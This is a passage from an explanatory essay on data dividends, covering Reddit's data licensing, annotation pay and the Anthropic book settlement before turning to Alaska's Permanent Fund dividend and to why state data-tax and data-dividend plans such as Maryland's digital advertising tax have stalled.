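If Reddit had shared its data licensing fees equally among its daily users, each would have received at most 31 cents for the third quarter of 2025. Reddit (2025) reported $36 million of "other revenue", which includes data licensing, for that quarter, and PPC Land gives 116 million daily users. If one daily user in a hundred wrote most of the posts worth training on, and only those users shared the money, each would have received at most $31 a quarter, or $124 a year, compared with Datacoup's $96.

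Reddit can charge AI companies for its users' posts because it controls access to the site. It is suing Anthropic for collecting posts without permission and alleges that Anthropic's bots visited the site 100,000 times. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that a federal judge found in September 2026 that Reddit's user agreement bound Anthropic. The agreement that lets Reddit license posts without paying the users who wrote them may therefore also let it charge AI companies for access to them.

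Reddit also has to keep other buyers from getting the posts for free. Reddit's opponents in another lawsuit claim that it shut out the search engines Bing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant on 1 July 2024 while Google kept its access under the $60 million deal, according to Rijo's *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (2026). They argue that this broke competition law. If they win, Reddit may find it harder to sell exclusive access, and the price of that access could fall.

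### People who make new data

AI developers also pay people to write questions, solve problems and rank a model's answers, work known as annotation. Pay varies widely. Time reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers and other specialists to train models, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average and more than $1.5 million a day in total. At that rate, Mercor would pay them about $550 million a year, over a third of the Bartz settlement.

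Annotators do not need a copyright to charge for their work. A doctor's written explanation of how she reached a diagnosis does not exist until she writes it, so a developer cannot copy it from a website. She can decline if the pay is too low. The pay she can ask for depends on how many others could do the job. In November 2025, according to press reports, Mercor ended a project that paid generalists $21 an hour and offered them similar work at $16.

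This is close to what Lanier and his co-authors wanted when they called for treating data as labour, but unlike someone receiving a data dividend, the doctor sells her explanation outright. If it helps to train a model that earns billions, she still gets only $85, and the work stops when the developer has enough examples.

### What the sellers have in common

The sellers who were paid could all stop a buyer from taking their data or make taking it expensive. Authors had copyright with fixed damages, Reddit had a user agreement and technical barriers, and annotators could decline the work. People without this power earn nothing from their data, even if it is valuable.

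The price then depends mostly on whether the buyer can get something similar elsewhere. Bartz fits this rule even though almost any one novel is replaceable, because the $3,000 was a penalty for downloading pirated copies. Anthropic could have bought the books instead, and it later spent many millions of dollars buying print copies in bulk and scanning them, which Alsup ruled was fair use. A second-hand paperback costs a few dollars, and its author gets nothing from the sale. A developer that buys its books from the start may never have to pay the $3,000. However, the ruling on training binds only the three writers who brought the case, and other courts may disagree.

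Sellers also have to be few enough to bargain with. Amazon can negotiate a contract with one newspaper, but negotiating with each of Reddit's 116 million daily users would cost $580 million, even at $5 of staff time per user. The number of people matters less if one deal can cover them all. The owners of 440,490 books could act together because a court let them sue as a class, with one set of lawyers. Annotators are numerous too, but recruiters hire them on standard terms.

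### Wikipedia and open-source code

Wikipedia is a good test of this pattern, because few sources are as useful for training or as hard to replace. Its volunteers have given up the right to charge by publishing under a licence that lets anyone reuse their text, even commercially, if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, still earns money from AI companies. Google became a customer of its paid data service in 2022, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity have also signed up. Since the articles are free, these companies are paying for a fast and reliable feed, which the foundation can withhold. The money supports the site rather than the editors, most of whom presumably never expected to be paid.

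Open-source programmers publish code for others to reuse, but they keep the copyright and many of their licences require credit, so on paper they have a right to enforce. In 2022, some programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code. By 2024, a judge had dismissed most of their claims. Few programmers register their copyright, so they usually cannot claim fixed damages, and those who give code away will struggle to prove that copying it cost them any sales.

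AI developers pay programmers by the hour to write new coding problems and solutions. A programmer might earn a good wage for an afternoon of this private work but nothing for ten years of public code, even if the public code improved the model more.

### Owners and intermediaries

One objection to relying on payments like these is that they mostly reward large owners. Bloomsbury, a British publisher, has 14,087 titles in the Bartz settlement, and Writer Beware estimates the publisher's half of the money for them at about $21 million. An author with one of those titles receives about $1,500. Some writers had no claim. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the game Dungeons & Dragons, owned about 400 of the listed books outright because writers had produced them for hire. It could have kept all $1.2 million but passed it on to the writers, according to Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast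 passes its Anthropic settlement share* (2026).

Ownership does decide who receives the money, but intermediaries also help small owners collect it. Bloomsbury's authors as a group should receive about as much as Bloomsbury does. The settlement's administrator found many of the owners through lists from the Authors Guild and more than 170 publishers, which probably helps explain the 91.3 per cent claim rate.

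Defenders of licensing can also point to collecting societies, which have paid small creators for more than a century. ASCAP, one of the American societies for music, works roughly like this:

1. Songwriters and music publishers authorise it to license public performances of their songs.
2. It sells radio stations, streaming services and bars a licence that covers its whole catalogue.
3. It estimates how often each song was played.
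4. It deducts its costs and divides the rest according to those plays.

ASCAP, which licenses music on behalf of songwriters, distributed about $1.7 billion in 2024 and has roughly a million members, an average of $1,700 each. Successful songwriters receive most of the money and many members receive little or nothing, but a bar owner would never have negotiated with any of them individually. In September 2025, Stim, a Swedish music rights society, began offering a licence for training AI on music.

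A society for training data would need a different way to divide the money, because nobody can count how often a model uses a book. It could copy the Bartz settlement's equal payment per work, which is crude but cheap to administer. The larger difficulty is that most personal data, such as a record of someone's searches or route to work, has no copyright for a society to license. Legislators would first have to give people a right over such data that they could transfer to a society, and require companies to buy a licence to use it.

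## Why does Alaska pay a dividend when data funds do not?

Alaska has paid its residents an equal share of its oil wealth every year since 1982. The payment was $1,000 in 2025 and $1,200 in 2026, far more than any data dividend has paid. The state owned the oil, so companies had to pay before they could drill for it, and voters made the government save part of the money. No government has had comparable control over data. But Alaska's dividend, which Newsom's team considered copying in 2019, is not guaranteed. Legislators now choose the amount each year, and in 2026 they set it at less than a third of what the state's formula would have paid.

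### From oil field to cheque

When Alaska became a state in 1959, the federal government let it choose about 103 million acres of public land. According to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Trustees for Alaska v. State* (1987), the Statehood Act required that if the state sold land it knew held minerals, it had to keep the minerals and lease out the right to extract them. If the state broke this rule, the federal government could take the land back. The state constitution also requires the legislature to manage natural resources "for the maximum benefit of its people", according to Ballotpedia's *Article VIII, Alaska Constitution*.

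In 1967 prospectors found a very large oil field on state land at Prudhoe Bay. Two years later, companies paid the state $900 million for leases, about seven times its entire budget of $124 million that year. Many Alaskans thought that the legislature spent the money too fast. In 1976 voters amended the constitution to put some of the oil income out of its reach, creating the Alaska Permanent Fund, a sovereign wealth fund (an investment fund owned by a state). It works roughly like this:

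1. Oil companies lease state land and pay royalties, which are a share of the value of the oil they produce.
2. The state puts at least 25 per cent of its royalties, lease rents and similar income into the fund's principal. Nobody can spend the principal without another constitutional amendment.
3. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, which the state owns, invests the money.
4. Earnings from selling investments, along with interest and other income, go into a separate account, the earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend.
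5. Each year the legislature moves up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value over five earlier years into the state budget.
6. The legislature decides how much of the budget to spend on dividends, and the state divides that sum equally among eligible residents, including children.

The 25 per cent requirement does not apply to the taxes that oil companies pay, so the state has to save only about a tenth of its total oil revenue. It has often chosen to save more. In the year to June 1981 it put $1.3 billion into the fund, over a third of its oil revenue.

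The fund's first deposit was $734,000, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). The corporation bought only US Treasury bonds at first, but now aims to hold 32 per cent of the fund in publicly traded shares and 20 per cent in bonds, with most of the rest in private companies, property and loans. By 30 June 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion, according to the corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). That is about $136,000 for each person the legislature expected to receive a dividend.

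Over the previous twelve months, the fund had received $535 million in royalties, earned $10.1 billion on its investments and paid $3.8 billion to the state. The dividend now comes mostly from shares, bonds and property that Alaska bought with past oil income. A government that copied the fund today would need to save for years before it could pay much.

### Equal payments by court order

The legislature first planned unequal dividends. A 1980 law would have paid each adult $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since statehood, so a newcomer would have received $50 and someone who had lived there throughout would have received $1,050. The Zobels, a couple who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued.

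In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with the couple. The state had argued that the scheme would persuade people to stay, encourage careful management of the fund and reward long-standing residents for their contributions. The Court answered that paying people extra for past years of residence could not advance the first two aims. It also ruled that rewarding past contributions was not a legitimate purpose, because a state allowed to do this might also vary university fees or taxes by length of residence. A footnote quoted a state legislator who pointed out that Alaska could not have built its oil pipeline without newcomers.

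Alaska switched to equal payments, and later that year 470,897 people received $1,000 each. Supporters hoped the dividend would give residents a personal interest in protecting the fund, according to Fortune (2025). The state's lawyers had warned that equal payments would instead lead people to press for risky investments and quick returns, because they would expect to share future income with many new arrivals. The fund's growth suggests the lawyers were too pessimistic about the investments. Alaskans have argued far more about how to spend the returns than about how to invest the fund.

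### A political right without a legal guarantee

For more than thirty years, a formula in state law set the dividend. The state added up the fund's net income over five years, took 21 per cent of the total and set aside half of that for dividends. If the fund earned $4 billion in each of the five years, the dividends would come to $2.1 billion, or about $3,230 for each of 650,000 people.

Someone who received every dividend from 1982 to 2024 got $52,831, according to figures from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division. That averages about $1,230 a year, though the amount varied from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022. Alaskans came to regard the money as theirs. In 1999, when oil had fallen to as little as $9 a barrel, the state asked voters whether the government could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and nearly 84 per cent voted no.

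The next collapse in oil prices did more damage. North Slope crude, the oil from Alaska's Arctic coast, fell from an average of about $108 a barrel in the year to June 2014 to about $50 three years later, leaving the state budget billions of dollars short. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for dividends, cutting it from $1.362 billion to $695.65 million. Each eligible resident received $1,022. Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that the veto was by far the hardest decision he had made as governor, but necessary to ensure future dividends.

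State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued to restore the money. They argued that the 1976 amendment let the legislature reserve the fund's income for dividends permanently, so that no governor could veto a payment. The amendment sends the income to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", and they thought the dividend formula was such a law.

The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state from reserving revenue for a special purpose, because its framers wanted each legislature and governor to keep control of spending. The court held that the 1976 amendment exempted oil money going into the fund, but not income coming out. The legislature must therefore approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it, as with spending on roads or schools.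 The Alaska Department of Law concluded that the ruling also made the legislature's own 2017 cut lawful.

Since then the dividend has depended on budget negotiations, as the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024) describes. In 2025 Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed about $3,900 per person, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Legislators approved $1,000, the smallest dividend in the state's history when adjusted for inflation. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025) lists more than 600,000 eligible recipients.

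Dunleavy tried again in 2026. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026) shows how the sum shrank on its way through the budget:

| Stage | Total for dividends | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's request | $2.37 billion | about $3,800 |
| House of Representatives | $992 million | about $1,500 |
| Senate and final budget | $674 million | $1,000 |

Alaska's 2026 dividend is $1,200 per person (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). That total includes $200 in energy relief, which the legislature added because the war in Iran had raised oil prices and brought the state unexpected revenue (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, 2026).

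Dividends have been squeezed because the fund's income now also pays for public services. It provides most of the state's general revenue, and Alaska has no state income tax. The legislature could take $4.0 billion from the fund for the 2026 budget, and the $1,000 dividends used about a sixth of that. Two years earlier, legislators had used a split of one-quarter for dividends and three-quarters for services. The 2025 dividend cost $685.3 million, more than any state department except education and health, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Dividends have tended to be larger in election years.

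Both sides of the dispute over the size of Alaska's dividend have a reasonable case. Paying the formula amount in 2026 would have taken hundreds of millions of dollars from the state's main savings account, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget*. The majority instead put most of the extra oil revenue into schools, infrastructure and help with energy costs. Will Stapp, a Republican in the minority, complained that the state was "absolutely swimming in money" and had chosen to spend it on other programmes.

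Keithley (2026) argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* that paying for government by reducing the dividend falls hardest on lower- and middle-income families. A dividend of $1,200 instead of $3,800 costs a family of four $10,400, which is a fifth of an income of $52,000 but only a fiftieth of an income of $520,000. An income tax that raised the same money could spread the cost more evenly. The comparison is less clear if the alternative is cutting services that poorer families use.

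Writing the dividend into the constitution would settle the legal question, but the state House rejected such a guarantee in April 2024, according to the Juneau Empire's *This year's Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*. The fund itself is also only partly protected. In the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2025), board chair Jason Brune warned that the legislature can spend the earnings reserve by a simple majority. Offsetting inflation in the year to June 2026 would have taken a transfer of about $1.5 billion from the reserve to the principal, but legislators moved nothing. The next year's budget includes a transfer of about that size.

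### Funds without cheques, and a cheque without a fund

Norway's oil fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, is worth about $2 trillion, more than twenty times as much as Alaska's, but it has never paid a dividend to individuals. The Norwegian government puts its oil and gas income into the fund and, as a guideline, spends about 3 per cent of the fund's value a year through the national budget. Split equally, that 3 per cent would give each of Norway's 5.6 million people more than $10,000 a year. Norwegians receive it as public services and lower taxes instead.

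The Canadian province of Alberta set up an oil fund in 1976, the same year as Alaska. It first saved 30 per cent of its oil and gas revenue, but that share was set only by ordinary law. The provincial government halved the share in the 1980s and stopped regular deposits in 1987. In 2006 Alberta sent each resident C$400, but it used a budget surplus, not the fund, and did not make the payment annual.

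Creating a public fund and paying citizens a dividend are separate decisions. Norway has a fund but pays no dividend, and Alberta briefly paid a dividend that did not depend on its fund. Alaska's constitution protects the saving, which has continued for nearly fifty years, but not the dividend, whose size has become an annual fight. Alaskans had to decide on the dividend separately and have had to keep defending it, though people who propose a data fund often treat it as the natural result of having a fund.

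### Did the dividend stop people working?

Some people worry that regular payments to everybody will make people work less. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this in a 2018 paper by comparing Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before 1982. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 per cent.

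One explanation for why the dividend did not reduce overall employment is that some people may have cut their hours, but Alaskans also spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then needed more staff. Employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell outside the state, which fits this explanation. But Alaska is an unusual state, and a payment of one or two thousand dollars a year is too small to replace a wage, so the result is weak evidence about a payment large enough to live on. Most data dividend proposals, however, have involved much smaller sums than Alaska's.

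### Who holds title

Alaska owned the land at Prudhoe Bay, so a company that refused the state's terms could not legally drill there. Because the lease set a royalty, the state did not have to prove afterwards how much its land had contributed to the company's profits. Companies collected personal data before governments asked about payment, and California's privacy act does not make the state or anyone else the owner of that data.

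*California “Data Dividend” Plan Would Hurt Consumers, Increase Government Power*, from the free-market Pacific Research Institute, argues that minerals belong to the state while data belongs to individuals, so a data dividend collected by the state would take what is theirs. The objection is fair if the state claims to own everybody's data, but it does not apply to a tax, because governments routinely tax income from things they do not own. Alaska itself taxes oil companies on top of charging them royalties.

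Ownership still matters in practice. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that the state's mining lease system was illegal because it charged miners neither rent nor royalties. Federal law therefore prevents Alaska from giving away minerals on the land that law covers. The data ownership bill in Congress would have been much closer to Alaska's system if it had likewise required companies to pay a minimum royalty, although Congress would have had to choose the rate.

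### Whether the asset runs out

Oil is used up when it is burned, so Alaskans had a reason to save the income from it. The US Supreme Court noted in *Zobel* that the state created the fund because it knew its reserves were finite. An Alaskan born in 2050 may have no oil income to share, but can still benefit from the stocks and bonds bought with oil money.

Unlike oil, data does not run out, because people keep producing it. This weakens the case for a savings fund and leaves legislatures without a deadline. Alaska had to act while the oil was flowing, but a legislature can delay a data tax by a year and lose only that year's revenue.

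Oil's natural scarcity also helps keep its price up. Copying a dataset costs almost nothing, so anyone who sells data has to restrict access to it, as Reddit does. A state selling data would have to do the same.

### Whether it can leave

An oil company that dislikes Alaska's royalty can leave, but the oil in Prudhoe Bay stays, and another company can lease the field. The Niskanen Center objected to Hughes's plan on the grounds that companies can move data elsewhere in minutes.

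Customers do not move as easily, so a tax based on in-state sales or users, like the one the California Data Dividends Working Group proposed, avoids much of this problem. It works well for advertising aimed at Californians, but it captures less of the value when data from one place earns money everywhere. Suppose an AI company trains a model partly on Californians' writing and earns $10 billion worldwide, including $1 billion from customers in California. A tax based on Californian sales would apply only to the $1 billion, although the writing helped earn all of it. Alaska, by contrast, can collect a royalty on every barrel of its oil, wherever the buyer burns it.

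### Whether anyone can measure it

Companies meter oil as it leaves the field, and North Slope crude has a market price. If a field produces 100,000 barrels in a day, the price is $67 and the royalty is an eighth, the companies owe the state $837,500. Companies and governments still dispute such sums. Alaska spent 15 years and more than $100 million on a lawsuit accusing 17 oil companies of underpaying royalties. The companies settled for just over $600 million.

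Data has no unit like the barrel of oil. A gigabyte of medical records and a gigabyte of holiday videos are the same amount of data but have very different uses. Most personal data also has no market price. The five methods of valuing Ana's film ratings gave values from 48 cents to $10, even though the company's income was known exactly.

This is a serious obstacle to a royalty on data but not to every tax. Norway collects much of its oil income through a 78 per cent tax on petroleum companies' profits. The amount due depends more on the companies' accounts than on the value of each barrel. A government could tax the profits of data-rich companies in the same way, without pricing anyone's records.

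### Whether everyone has an equal claim

Oil "belongs equally to all Alaskans", Marinescu said in an interview republished by the University of Pennsylvania School of Social Policy & Practice. No resident made the oil, so none can claim to have contributed more of it. People make data in very different amounts, so someone who has written 5,000 product reviews may feel entitled to more than someone who has written none.

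The history of Alaska's dividend weakens this contrast. Alaskan legislators also wanted to pay more to people they thought had contributed more, and the state paid equal amounts only after the US Supreme Court blocked their scheme. Equal shares are possible for data too, as Gyeonggi showed, but they would be harder to defend if the payments were called wages.

### The money per person

Alaska also had very few people to share its revenue, an advantage unrelated to the nature of oil. In the year to June 1981, the state received $13,632 in oil revenue for each adult resident, according to the US Supreme Court. The California Data Dividends Working Group assumed a tax that would raise about $33 per resident.

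Saving would increase the Californian figure, but slowly. If California put all $1.31 billion a year into a fund, earned 5 per cent a year after inflation and paid out nothing for fifty years, the fund would reach about $274 billion. A yearly withdrawal of 5 per cent, the maximum Alaska allows, would be worth about $345 for each of today's Californians. If legislators spent five-sixths of that on public services, as Alaska's did in 2026, the cheque would be about $58.

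## Which explanation of the stalling fits the cases?

Data dividends may have stalled because no government owns data the way Alaska owned its oil, but there are at least six other explanations. The payments may have been too small for anyone to fight for. A few companies with a lot to lose may have outlasted millions of people with little to gain. Privacy groups objected, the law limited what states could tax, the plans were vague, and users already received free services in return for their data.

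Most of these obstacles were present in most of the failures, so an obstacle's presence is weak evidence that it caused them. A better test is whether any scheme paid people despite the obstacle, and whether any failed without it.

### Payments too small to fight for

In 2020, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out that Facebook's revenue was about $7 per user per quarter worldwide, and its profit was much lower. No law could make the company hand over all its revenue, so a user might get a few dollars a year for their personal information, and few people would contact their representative over so small a payment.

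The public was not hostile to the idea. In a Morning Consult/Politico poll in February 2019, the month of Newsom's speech, 45 per cent supported a data dividend, 28 per cent opposed it and 27 per cent had no view. The figures do not show how many of the supporters would have done anything about it.

But a larger sum did not help either. Hughes's tax would have given each American adult about $400 a year, and no member of Congress seems to have turned it into a bill, whereas Gyeonggi did make payments, of ten cents a card.

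A small sum per person can also be a large sum for a state. In June 2026 Illinois enacted a monthly charge on social media platforms for each user in the state. Officials expect it to raise $200 million, according to *Illinois Governor Signs Budget, Imposing New Tax on Social Media Companies* (Cortright, 2026). That is only about $16 per resident, but $200 million matters to a legislature looking for revenue. Small payments therefore explain Yang's failure to build a mass movement much better than they explain California's failure to pass a tax.

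### No clear owner

The American Action Forum makes the best case that users have no claim to the data. It says users and platforms create data together, since there would be no search data without Google. It also divides data into three kinds: what a user volunteers, such as her age and photographs; what the platform observes, such as which posts she opens; and what it then infers about how people like her tend to behave. Her claim is strongest for the photographs, but advertisers pay for the inferences.

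The think tank decides who should control a jointly made asset using a theory for which Oliver Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics. The standard example is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. Once GM had built its production around those bodies, Fisher could have threatened to stop deliveries unless GM paid more. Fear of such a threat makes both sides invest too little. Under the theory, control should therefore go to the side whose investment matters more, which the think tank thinks is the platform in the case of data.

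This is a reasonable argument about control, but GM paid for its car bodies and paid again when it bought Fisher. In the theory, the side that gives up control can be compensated at the start, so a platform could control the data and still owe something for it.

Huq's proposed public trust does not depend on individual ownership, and he notes that cities in the United States, Europe and Canada have begun to experiment with limited data trusts. No state has gone as far as he proposes. But a state can collect a tax even if no one owns the data, so the lack of an owner is a weak explanation for the failure of California's tax plans.

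### A few companies against millions of users

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A policy that would cost a few companies a great deal gives each of them good reason to pay for lobbyists. If the benefits are spread thinly over millions of people, each person can leave the campaigning to others and still collect a share. Large groups therefore tend to stay unorganised unless they can compel people to join or offer members something extra.

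Glazer's 2024 fee on data-funded advertising fits the theory well. It would have cost Amazon, Google and Meta an average of $167 million a year each, but the total was only about $13 per Californian. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers advance tax on Big Tech to help fund news industry* (2024) lists three technology trade groups and the state and local chambers of commerce among the opponents. The supporters were journalists' unions, small newspapers, and online and nonprofit news outlets.

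At the bill's first committee hearing, the only witness to discuss the tax came from CalTax, a business-backed group that opposes tax increases, according to Kearns and Capouet (2024). The two witnesses in favour talked about local news. Nobody testified for the people whose data the companies were using. The committee passed the bill 4–1, though several members voted for it with misgivings. Henry Stern, who had written the 2019 commission bills, was a co-author of the bill (California Target Book, *SB 1327*, 2024).

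Olson's theory does not explain why companies sometimes lose. One reason they do is that a rich and determined person can do the organising for everybody else. California's privacy act also had millions of unorganised beneficiaries, but it passed in 2018 because Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had paid to put a stricter version on the ballot and agreed to withdraw it if legislators acted.

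Companies have also been losing in other states. MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 80 bills to tax digital goods and services in 22 states this year, 12 of which had become law by late July. Illinois and Utah, which has a Republican legislature, both passed taxes on targeted advertising. New Jersey now charges data collectors and brokers an annual fee that rises with the number of residents whose data they hold, which is close to the data dependence tax that the Working Group designed for California. According to NJPP's *New Jersey Makes Data Brokers Pay for Collecting Your Information* (2026), the fee starts at $5,000 and reaches $1.5 million for companies with data on more than 4.5 million people, which works out to at most 33 cents a person.

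None of these laws pays residents anything. Utah will spend its money on youth programmes, which comes closest to the public goods the Working Group wanted. Journalists organised and got a promise of newsroom funding, while data dividend supporters had no comparable organisation. Olson's theory may therefore be better at predicting who receives the money than whether companies have to pay it.

### The case against putting a price on privacy

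Privacy groups objected to the idea before anyone had written a plan. Within days of Newsom's speech, Adam Schwartz, a lawyer at EFF, said that if Newsom meant pay-for-privacy, "we're very, very opposed." Richard Holober of the Consumer Federation of California said such schemes meant privacy for only the wealthy. Both comments appear in the Benton Institute's *Privacy Groups Disturbed by California Governor’s Data-Dividend Plan*.

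In its 2019 reply to Newsom, EFF agreed that consumers deserved more from companies that profit from their data, but argued that the "dividend" should be stronger privacy law. It wanted people to be able to sue companies that broke the state's privacy act, and it wanted companies to ask permission before sharing data rather than share it until people object. California's constitution already guarantees a right to privacy.

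EFF gives its full argument in the 2020 essay. It begins with the principle that people should not put a price on their privacy, since they would not put one on their freedom of speech, and then makes practical arguments.

- **Companies would set the price.** They know most about what the data earns and have every reason to value it low. Oregon's health data bill would have let them choose the figure.
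- **The price ignores the harm.** A company may pay less than a penny for someone's location, which could cost that person their safety if a stalker got hold of it. Brokers sold lists of 1,000 people with conditions such as depression or anorexia for $79, or eight cents a person.
- **People cannot foresee the use.** Most would tell a stranger where they went to high school for nothing. A mortgage lender might use the answer to infer that they belong to a group less likely to repay.
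- **The poor would sell first.** Small payments appeal most to people who are short of money, and data already helps companies to discriminate against many of them. Privacy would become something that only the better-off could afford to keep.
- **Payment would excuse the collection.** Once companies had paid, they could treat the privacy question as closed and carry on as before.

EFF cited AT&T as an example of pressure on the poor. The company had said it would take $5 to $10 a month off phone bills for customers who agreed to more targeted advertising. That is $60 to $120 a year, roughly what Datacoup paid, and up to $480 a year for a low-income family with four phones.

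The claim that the payments would be trivial is in some tension with the claim that they would push poor people into selling their data. Both can be true of $5 a month, because a poor household may need that money for groceries even if a richer one would barely notice it. But raising the payment would address the first objection and strengthen the second, so no price for individual data would satisfy EFF.

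The public programmes that the California Data Dividends Working Group proposed avoid this problem. A newborn would get a savings account whether her parents used Facebook every day or had never joined, so nobody could earn more by giving up more privacy. An equal cheque for every resident, which the group rejected for other reasons, would have the same advantage. I think this fully answers the worry that the poor would sell first. It is also a good answer to the worry that companies would set the price, because a legislature would set the tax rate.

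It does less well on the last point. A state that spends revenue from data has a reason to want more data collected, much as Alaska has a reason to want more drilling, and it might hesitate to restrict tracking if schools depended on the tax. EFF also opposes any policy that leads people to think of their data in terms of money. The law that created New Jersey's fee also restricts the collection and sale of sensitive data such as religious beliefs, so a legislature can raise money from data and protect privacy at the same time. Nobody can know yet whether the restrictions will survive once the state relies on the money.

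The privacy objection explains the stalling best for the kind of dividend that Yang wanted. Newsom's allies in the privacy movement might have backed a fund, or at least tolerated one, but he never gave them a definite proposal. Press reports on Glazer's bill do not list privacy groups among its opponents.

### State and federal law

A week after Newsom's speech, Akin Gump told its clients that a dividend funded by a new tax would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature or approval in a statewide ballot. This was a real obstacle, but Democrats could have met the two-thirds requirement alone, because they held more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses in 2019. When Glazer's bill won a two-thirds vote in the Senate five years later, one Republican voted for it and six of the 32 Democrats did not.

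The federal Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 forbids states from taxing electronic commerce unless they generally impose the same tax on similar goods and services sold in other ways. A state may therefore tax advertising in general, but not internet advertising alone.

Maryland has tested this limit for five years. In 2021 its legislature overrode the governor's veto and imposed a tax on the revenue companies earn from digital advertising in the state. Only companies with at least $100 million in worldwide revenue pay it, and the rate climbs from 2.5 per cent to 10 per cent as that worldwide revenue grows. The litigation has gone as follows:

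1. A trial court ruled the tax unlawful, but in 2023 the Supreme Court of Maryland set that ruling aside because the companies should have asked the state for refunds first.
2. In August 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a part of the law that stopped companies from showing the tax as a separate charge on customers' bills. It left the tax in place.
3. On 14 August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court, which is an administrative agency despite its name, ruled the tax unlawful and ordered refunds with interest to Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock.
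4. In September the state appealed, according to MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026).

Maryland had argued that digital advertising was a different service because software buys and places it automatically, using data such as people's searches and shopping histories. In *Apple Inc. v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026), a Maryland Tax Court judge rejected the distinction, reasoning that all advertising aims to get people to buy or do something, so a billboard and a banner ad are similar services. The ruling weakens the case for taxing advertising on the grounds that it uses personal data, since that use was most of what Maryland said made digital advertising different.

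The sliding rate also violated the US Constitution's protection of trade between states. The judge compared two companies that each earn $10 million from digital advertising in Maryland. One has $100 million in worldwide revenue and owes $250,000, while the other has just over $15 billion and owes $1 million. In Peacock's case, the judge also found that exempting broadcasters and news organisations violated the First Amendment, according to CalTax's *Court Strikes Down Maryland’s Digital Advertising Tax* (2026).

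The Tax Court suggested in a footnote that it might have reached an entirely different conclusion if Maryland had put a similar tax on other advertising, and that a uniform sales tax on all advertising could also have helped the state.

This reasoning favours the cruder California plan, the Working Group's tax, because a state tax looks more like a tax on the internet the more closely it follows the income from online data. Glazer's fee, which only three internet companies would have paid, looks vulnerable under the federal act. CalTax's *Internet Taxes Approved by Senate* (2024) reports that business groups were already questioning the fee's legality. The Working Group's tax would have applied to supermarkets as well as social networks, and its brackets ignored business elsewhere. This design was unfair to supermarkets, but it might have saved the tax in court.

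Utah tried to avoid the problem by taxing "targeted" advertising, which it defines by the use of individual data profiles rather than the internet. Critics reply that only online advertisers could meet the definition. In September NetChoice, a technology trade group, challenged both Illinois taxes in court on constitutional grounds and under the federal act, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Sues To Strike Down Illinois Taxes On Targeted Ads, Social Platforms* (2026).

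The Maryland ruling does not bind other states, but the case had slowed them well before it ended. Most states that had considered such a tax, including California, waited to see whether Maryland's would survive, according to a Bloomberg Tax report quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026). That may help explain why nobody in California introduced the Working Group's plan. The case cannot explain the stalling in 2019, before Maryland passed its tax, or the failure of Stern's commission bills, which imposed no tax. It also cannot explain the failures in Congress, because the federal act restricts only state and local governments.

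Maryland collected its digital ad tax despite legal doubt. By July 2026 it had taken in about $535.5 million, according to Avalara's *Maryland digital ad tax struck down* (2026), or around $86 per resident over the life of the tax. The state has not spent the money, in case it has to give it back.

### Plans without details

The Berggruen Institute acknowledged that the questions Newsom left open had raised doubts about a data dividend. AI has added more questions. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) asks whether the company that trains a model or the one that sells a product built on it should pay, whether only companies with high revenue should owe anything, and how to count the pieces of data in a model.

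These questions are hard, but legislatures often pass laws without settling them. MultiState points out that Illinois set its social media charge at 10 to 50 cents per user per month without saying how to count dormant accounts, people with several accounts or visitors from other states. New Jersey's legislative analysts could not estimate how much the broker fee would raise and called the amount "indeterminate", but the bill still passed.

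Detailed proposals, such as Glazer's bill and RadicalxChange's draft law, have failed too. Vagueness may also be a symptom of weak political commitment. A governor who badly wanted a data dividend would have had somebody write a plan, and I think Newsom's version lacked one more because he didn't want it enough than because it was hard to design.

### Payment in free services

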